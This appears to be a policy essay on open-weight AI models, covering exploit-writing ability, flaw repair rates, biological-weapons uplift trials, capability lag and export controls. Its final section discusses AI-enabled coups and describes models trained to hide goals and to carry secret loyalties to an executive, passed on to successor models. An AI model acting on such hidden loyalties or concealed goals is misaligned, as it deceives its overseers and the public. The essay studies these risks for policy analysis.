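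Z.ai argues that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools (Baptista and Chen). It released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai benefits commercially when people adopt its models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from arguments for controlled access. Its point about small teams is still fair, because many of them write software that large companies depend on, and few can afford a specialist to audit it.

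GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), too many for an ordinary laptop to run, so most of these small teams would have to rent a machine or pay a hosting company. Attackers face the same cost, but they can recover it from one successful extortion, while a volunteer who finds and repairs a flaw usually earns nothing.

### More flaws found than repaired

Whether AI helps defenders depends heavily on r, the share of discovered flaws that they repair. The public evidence on r is discouraging. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%.

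In May the rate for serious flaws had been about 14%. The two counts may cover different kinds of flaw, but if they are roughly comparable, reports grew almost tenfold in six months while repairs grew almost threefold.

The rate is low partly because many of the reports are recent and maintainers sensibly leave minor flaws until later. Large companies do much better with their own products, as Mozilla did with Firefox, so an average across all software doesn't show the wide gap between well-staffed companies and volunteers.

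Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. More than 100,000 flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4% (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, the number of exploited flaws also about doubled, from 700 or fewer to roughly 1,400. Defenders also have to predict which flaws attackers will exploit.

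AI can help repair software flaws as well as find them. A model can draft a fix and test whether the program still works. Someone who knows the software usually has to check the fix, though, because a bad one can break something that thousands of other programs rely on. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Open models make it easier for everyone to draft and test fixes, but they do little to provide the trusted maintainers and the time needed to check and install them.

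### The short run and the long run

For now, wide access to models that write exploits probably helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while thousands of reported flaws remain unfixed. The rise in attacks since September fits this explanation, although resold access to closed models also contributed. So far the increase has mainly been in the number and speed of familiar attacks. Withholding the weights of the strongest exploit-writing models should slow that increase, but basic security in poorly protected organisations would stop many of the same attacks, whichever model the attackers used.

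The delay would help most if defenders could use the models in the meantime. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Half a year is enough time for a company like Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in a browser, but many volunteer projects would need longer to repair theirs at the pace recorded in Anthropic's ledger.

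In the long run, defenders have some advantages. They can search a program before anyone else sees it, redesign the parts that keep failing and protect every user with one repair. A program also contains a limited number of flaws. As models get closer to finding every flaw that can be found, a defender who repairs them all could leave attackers with very few to exploit, as in the last row of the example above. New software will keep adding flaws, so defenders would have to routinely check for them as they write it.

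That outcome is plausible but far from certain, and it would require much wider access for defenders than Project Glasswing gave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to steer the balance towards safety as unresolved. The evidence from cybersecurity therefore favours temporary limits on the most dangerous abilities over a permanent monopoly. Even then, some hospital equipment and factory controllers cannot accept updates and will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

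## Biological weapons: a harder case for openness

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer, because scientists must develop and test a vaccine or treatment, factories must make it, and clinics must deliver it. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about a year after the outbreak began, which was exceptionally fast, but by then the disease had killed more than a million people.

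A biological attack might need only a few people, since a contagious virus spreads by itself once released. Defenders also lack the long-run advantage they may have in cybersecurity, because they can't find and repair nearly every weakness in the human body, as they can hope to do with a program.

### Amodei's asymmetry and Zuckerberg's answer

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Dario Amodei worried that biology would have "a strong attacker-defender asymmetry". Capable enough models might help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if it went well. His example of defence going well was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted tests before release to settle whether this worry was justified.

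Mark Zuckerberg addressed the danger two weeks later in his essay for Meta. He wants governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster and AI companies to keep reducing the biological risks of their models. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

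Biological weapons are a partial exception to his general argument. He argues that everyone would be safer if they each had a superintelligent lawyer or security expert, but he doesn't say the same of biological expertise. Instead he relies on governments to keep dangerous materials from people who would misuse them. He still wants everyone to have the models, because he thinks that restricting capabilities centralises power and that wider scientific ability will reduce harm in the long run.

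Zuckerberg takes some reassurance from the fact that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. If attacks have been rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, better AI may not change much. But if some people have wanted to and lacked the skill, the record is little guide to what would happen if a model could supply it.

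His promise to change course works better for closed models than for open ones, because a company can restrict its own service within hours of a near miss but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Waiting for a harmful example is also risky because the first one might be a pandemic.

### What the models know

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model and about level with other open-weight models. According to Zhang, the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released the model after concluding, Zhang reports, that doing so could add new biological capabilities.

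Open-weight models now score higher than the expert benchmark on several such tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with twelve others. The expert scores below are at least as high as those of typical specialists, who on some tests answered only questions in their own fields.

| Subject of the test | Expert score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
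|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work on dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the last test. Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that its release would not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This is a judgement of marginal risk, so any developer whose model resembles its rivals' can give the same rating, however much biological knowledge the models contain.

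Reflection also tested whether models could help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Beam averaged 28% and the best model 46%. Nobody placed a real order, so the scores don't show that a supplier would have been fooled. But they matter for Zuckerberg's answer, which depends on physical controls continuing to work as models improve. Those controls are also incomplete, since Britain's guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

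Written tests are becoming less useful for tracking the danger. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions are no longer informative about models. Models' recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

Models can also pass much of their knowledge on to people who lack it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several frontier models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks done entirely on computers. The novices with AI did better on seven of eight sets of tests, and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports a roughly fourfold gain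 in accuracy among 57 novices. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to grow one. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, gave them a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no scientific instruction. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

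The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. The other 76 participants could use the internet but not AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but even that fell just short of statistical significance.

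Because so few people finished, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate benefit. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances, but a fivefold benefit looks unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

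These results at first seemed to show that novices lacked practical skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed participants' chats and laboratory notebooks with a colleague. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reports another cause.

In one task, participants had to choose the right starting materials before doing any work by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was 41%.

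The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but it might not, because some people who chose the wrong materials would probably have failed at the lab work anyway.

### Who gains the most

Biologists disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI mainly gives people working alone information and help with problems, and that the physical work still holds them back.

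The review is less reassuring about organised groups, which can combine AI's advice with their members' skills and equipment. Laboratory insiders are also a danger because they can bypass many of the usual checks. States may gain proportionally less because they already employ specialists, but even a small improvement could matter to a government with advanced laboratories.

A trial of novices may therefore miss the people most able to turn good advice into a weapon. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts, though it expects these to be much harder to design. The review also warns against comparing results from different kinds of study. The fourfold gain on computer tests and the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory measure different things, so neither shows that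 the other is wrong.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. It did not say that any of the scientists meant harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked the activity though no law required it to. In October Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service, MI5, said that the outcome he feared had not yet happened, according to EconoTimes.

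These five cases may not be the "harmful examples" Zuckerberg has in mind, since nobody has shown that they led to harm. But Anthropic found them only because it can monitor how people use Claude. Open distribution therefore makes it harder to notice the warning signs that are supposed to prompt a change of strategy.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from open weights

Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, but a developer might still publish the model safely if it had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues studied this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering such material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that filtering resists tampering about ten times better than defences added later.

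Filtering training data is harder to undo than refusals because the attacker has to teach the model the subject, not just bring out knowledge it already has. That takes suitable data, skill and computing power. Enough retraining could still undo filtering, and a user can give a filtered model scientific papers to read, so filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. To offer advanced virology to vetted laboratories, a developer would have to train a second model at great expense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

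The method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, most of the learning happens in the virology module, and the rest of the model changes less or not at all. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject. The developer can therefore make several versions of the model from one training run, with or without each module.

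The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. They then retrained the models on the excluded material, as an attacker would. Both the modular and the filtered models strongly resisted relearning it. A model treated with MaxEnt, a method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject, recovered nearly all its lost ability, which suggests that MaxEnt had only suppressed the knowledge.

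The modular method also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect, which matters because nobody can correctly label every document in the vast collections that developers use. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, the modular method isolated the dangerous knowledge more effectively.

An open-weight developer could use the method to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a closed service. Programmers and hospitals using the open version would lose very little, but vaccine researchers would lose more, especially in countries where nobody had arranged vetted access.

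The evidence comes from small models, however. The largest that Roland and colleagues tested had five billion weights, about one six-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the removed subject, larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size, which is encouraging, but they still contained more knowledge of it than smaller models did. A frontier model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from general biology. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

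Developers can already filter training data, but not all of them use filters to remove material about weapons. Reflection AI removed sexual material and unnecessary personal data from Beam's training text, but put off filters for specific harms until future models.

### What would change each side's mind

A new laboratory trial could give supporters of openness a warning before anyone was hurt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a repeat of the Active Site trial. They expected that if it found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Such a result should persuade someone with Zuckerberg's views to keep advanced virology out of open weights.

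People who share Amodei's worry should worry less if trials that included people with some biological training kept finding little benefit from current models with safeguards removed. Faster defence would also weaken the case for restriction. It could come from vaccines that reached the public within weeks, or from the air filters and home tests that Vitalik Buterin wants, which don't require anyone to design a new drug first. The case would also weaken with proof that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a frontier model and that determined attackers cannot put it back.

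GovAI recommends running laboratory trials about every six months. The Active Site team finished its experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had released stronger models. Requiring a full trial of each new model before release would delay every release by months, but relying on old trials could mean missing a sudden improvement.

Tests may also fail to settle the question as Amodei hopes. According to Zhang, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had similar doubts in 2025 about whether their models could help novices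 make biological weapons. These companies released the models with extra safeguards, which would protect far less if the weights were public.

A testing rule therefore needs a default for unclear results. Few strong open-weight models will pass if developers must prove that a model is safe, while nearly all will pass if regulators must prove that it is dangerous, at least until a trial or an attack shows that one is. In most fields, it would be reasonable to put the burden on regulators, because people can correct a mistake after they notice it. For advanced virology, putting the burden on developers is easier to defend, because they can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back weights they have already published.

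That argument is a reason to withhold only models with this one group of abilities. At least 13 open-weight models already score above the expert baseline on tests of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, so a stricter rule could only keep future models from adding to what those models can do.

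## How long can restrictions hold?

A company can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation only until someone else publishes a model that has it. The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match what closed frontier models could already do. Any plan to give defenders a head start, such as Project Glasswing, has to fit inside that lag. Most measurements made in 2026 fall between three and seven months.

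### Measuring the lag

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well. It measured the lag as the time between the open and closed models' release dates.

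The main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacking websites and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

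AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step company network it later used to test Kimi K3. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests through most of 2025.

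The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each attempt would probably not get as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services, so real costs may differ.

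AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance. It trusts the results from the networks less than those from the short tasks. It has only a few networks, and a model with the hacking skill for the next step may still stall because it plans badly over long periods. AISI also warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

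*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testers at CAISI, also found the model about four months behind in hacking, but six months behind overall. The apparent gap depended heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Public tests can become too easy to separate the best models, and their questions can end up in training data.

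*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against tracking the gap with one fixed set of tests, for the related reason that every test is a product of its time. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would disappear on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

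In hacking, the gap may be wider than AISI's short tasks suggested, since Barry's index later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The evidence that the lag is short is therefore clearer than the evidence that it is shrinking. All these measurements start from a closed model's release, so they leave out any earlier period when only its developer could use it.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

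Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. In Anthropic's tests, the two models produced working exploits about equally often. Defenders therefore had under five months to find flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them, and most had less.

| Who could search for flaws | With which model | Starting | Days before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
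|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first 50 or so partners | Mythos Preview | 7 April | 143 |
| About 150 organisations added later | Mythos Preview | June | Under 90 |
| Anyone with suitable hardware | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 73 |
| Z.ai's selected partners | GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 14 |

Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. By that standard, Anthropic's first partners had time for one round of fixes and part of a second, while the organisations that joined in June did not have time for one. Defenders gained a little time after 28 August because attackers also had to learn to use the new model.

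Open models improved quickly over the summer. ExploitBench awards points for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, scored 32%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though the testers did not all use the same set-up. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach Mythos Preview's level within six to twelve months, and at least one company roughly reached it at writing exploits in under three months.

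Anthropic's restriction still had some value after August. By then the company's vetted customers could use Mythos 5, which scored 78% on ExploitBench in the comparison that Z.ai gave Baptista and Chen. If closed models keep improving, vetted defenders can stay a few months ahead even as older abilities become public.

A moving head start of this kind suits software flaws, which people can repair one after another, much better than it suits biological threats.

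### How capability spreads

Developers catch up by several routes, and keeping a model's weights secret blocks only one of them directly.

Published research lets newcomers build on earlier work. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's open Llama model and its design, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that Z.ai used two open-source tools, slime and SAO, to train GLM-5.3. Even if a government discouraged future publication, engineers in other countries could keep using the methods they already know.

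Anyone allowed to use a closed model can partly copy it through distillation, though the copy may reproduce some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits. This is plausible, because a model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples of them to train on.

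Nobody outside the companies can easily check how much distillation has helped. Amodei considers it a major reason for China's progress, but Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the allegations against Chinese companies unproven. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to its own further training on longer and more varied tasks. If that is the full explanation, blocking distillation would not have prevented the model from gaining that ability.

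Stealing a model's weights would almost eliminate the lag for the thief, but no such theft has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can estimate how much theft has shortened it in practice.

Smuggled chips help developers train their own models. Gomes cites a smuggling case involving $160 million worth of chips, which would be about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. That number could support serious research but is a small fraction of what the largest companies use. Developers can also rent chips in other countries through cloud services.

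Falling costs let more people use AI capabilities after a model is released. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes Barry's index, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $15 now would cost about $1.15 in a year and 9 cents in two years.

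That estimate is for the cost of using models. Gomes points out that costs have fallen most for running models that are already trained, while training remains expensive. The number of people who can use a published ability may therefore grow much faster than the number of companies that can create it. That is a reason to restrict the few developers near the frontier rather than try to police users after a release.

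### Chip controls

Chips are easier to control than research papers because they are physical goods and few factories can make the best ones. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds.

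In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of compute leaves their country about two years behind. The scores of released Chinese models suggest a much smaller gap. Both could be true if Chinese companies have used scarce chips efficiently but cannot run as many experiments or serve as many customers.

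American policy has also changed direction. The Commerce Department abandoned a rule on exports of model weights in May 2025, according to a forum post also called *The Open-Weight Paradox*. That December, the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee. H200s were among the chips the smugglers had moved.

Chip controls may delay Chinese models while making their developers more likely to publish them, because a company short of chips, as Moonshot was, has a reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. The delay probably matters more for the most dangerous abilities, since no company can publish a model it was unable to train. But even a successful chip policy would not stop anyone from downloading models that have already been published.

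### What a ban on open weights could do

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government might forbid its own companies from publishing weights, forbid people from using foreign models, or penalise the foreign companies that publish them. These policies would have very different effects.

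Raschka's measurements give a rough idea of what limits on publishing weights would achieve. If the United States had stopped American companies from publishing weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available, and the lag in December would still have been 93 days. If Chinese companies had kept their weights private while American ones continued to publish, the lag to the best American model would have been 177 days, giving defenders almost three more months. The comparison covers general ability on one date, and developers would have behaved differently under different rules. Still, it suggests that publication decisions in China currently affect the lag more than those in the United States.

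An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

A ban on using Chinese models would mainly bind people who obey the law. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that such a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares the ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. The Atlantic Council quotes a July letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies said open models keep AI's gains from going to "a few hands". Those three companies sell chips, cloud services or servers to people who run open models, so they would benefit if the models stayed legal.

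Penalties could give foreign developers a reason to hold back future models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration was almost certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Listing a company could deprive it of chips and software, but would not remove its existing models from anyone's computer.

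Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For open weights, a government needs to act before publication, while only a few companies have the files.

American law makes restrictions difficult. Cheung and Wang say that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. It is also unclear whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advises building speech protections into any licensing system before that question is settled. Even controls on closed models can be challenged in court. A customer has sued over the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

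### What Beijing allows

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, therefore infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that open releases bring Chinese technology into foreign products, attract investors and staff, and challenge the high prices of American companies.

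Chinese leader Xi Jinping praised open source in a July 2026 speech, which some people took as a firm commitment. Webster points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that "open source" is such a loose term in Chinese policy that Beijing could withdraw AI models without abandoning the slogan.

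Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or proof that a model could help make a biological weapon would be more likely than fear of dissidents to make Beijing impose new controls. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with open models, because the state already monitors the internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Even after such an attack or proof, Beijing might require safer training data or stronger refusals and still allow publication.

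Webster also thinks officials may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, since their models are about six months ahead. China could then block the next open release in time. This approach would work for a danger that American companies noticed and disclosed, but not for one that appeared only after a Chinese company had published its weights.

On 17 August Webster asked what Beijing would do if an open model became as capable as Mythos. Three days earlier, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. It gave selected partners early access and planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons.

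Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, and Beijing did not prevent it. The two-week delay was useful for testing the model but far too short for most software owners to prepare. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights after release. The licence described in *GLM-5.3* requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, so a criminal gang running its own copy would not need one. The delay may matter more as a precedent, since Z.ai has now accepted that some abilities justify waiting and could wait longer next time.

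On 16 October, Beijing proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of exports that are banned or require permission. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives further details of the draft from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would restrict models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, have more than two trillion weights, or rank among the world's ten most capable. It would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data". Foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites and apps, so a Chinese company could sell access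 to a model whose weights it was not allowed to release.

However, the proposal is much less strict than a ban. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licences and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases and overseas licensing, according to the account Stan cites.

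Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation was still open. The model has about three trillion weights, well over the draft's limit. Kimi K3 was also over the limit, with 2.8 trillion weights according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Beijing has therefore given itself a way to stop open releases but has continued to allow very strong ones.

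Chinese companies may also close their models for business reasons. Webster notes that Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 while seeking a share of revenue from companies that host the model. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it needs other companies' computers less than Moonshot does. If smaller Chinese developers obtained more chips, they might close their best models too.

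### Where restricted users go

As Gomes argues, restrictions can push people towards suppliers that nobody oversees. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that this can happen even to the victim of an attack.

This is a strong objection to broad restrictions, but it does not show that restrictions fail. In July, an attacker without access to the best American models could use Kimi K3, but it got much less far than those models in the simulated network attack. Having to use a weaker model made such an attacker less capable for a few months, which was the purpose of the restriction. This benefit would shrink if models like Kimi K3 caught up with the best American models sooner.

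Many people would choose open models for privacy or because they are much cheaper, even if every closed model were available to everyone. The popularity of Chinese models is therefore a poor measure of how many users American restrictions have driven away.

The more serious harm may come later, because customers who leave a closed service give other suppliers revenue and a reason to keep improving their models. That could shorten the lag for everyone, including criminals. The subsidised, monitored services that Gomes discusses would keep more of these customers, though people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

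A government or company that restricts a dangerous ability has good reason to restrict only that ability and to approve legitimate users quickly. Also blocking ordinary security work would lead law-abiding organisations to rely on unsupervised models, and they might not switch back when the rules were relaxed.

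## How those with exclusive control could abuse it

If a restriction keeps a strong model from the public for six months, anyone exempt from it, perhaps a company's executives or a few officials, has sole use of the model during that time. The danger depends on what the model can do and who could stop them from misusing it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They consider company heads, heads of state and military officials most likely to try. Their argument is about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and could control robots that do a soldier's job.

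### Replacing soldiers and officials

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to run departments, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

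Refusals like these don't always stop an abuse, but they slow it down and alert other people. An army of robots that obeyed one commander would remove this check. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' work, and a new ruler could discard even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, but they describe how this could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the systems were bought. In their scenario, an army hurries to buy robots during a crisis with a rival country and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it.

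Training robots to put the law first is hard, because in a constitutional crisis a president, a legislature and a court may disagree about what the law requires. An army also won't want robots that refuse orders in battle whenever the law is unclear.

A leader could also gain a great deal of power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every political opponent for minor offences while ignoring the same offences by supporters. Human officials might refuse or tell a journalist.

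### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could appear to serve an army or the public while secretly working for someone else. An executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army might eventually buy one of them. By then, the company might have few human employees left to notice.

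Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. A model with a real secret loyalty to one person would have to pursue that person's interests flexibly in situations nobody had planned for. Building one would have taken so much technical work that the builder's coworkers would probably have noticed. That protection weakens as AI replaces those coworkers.

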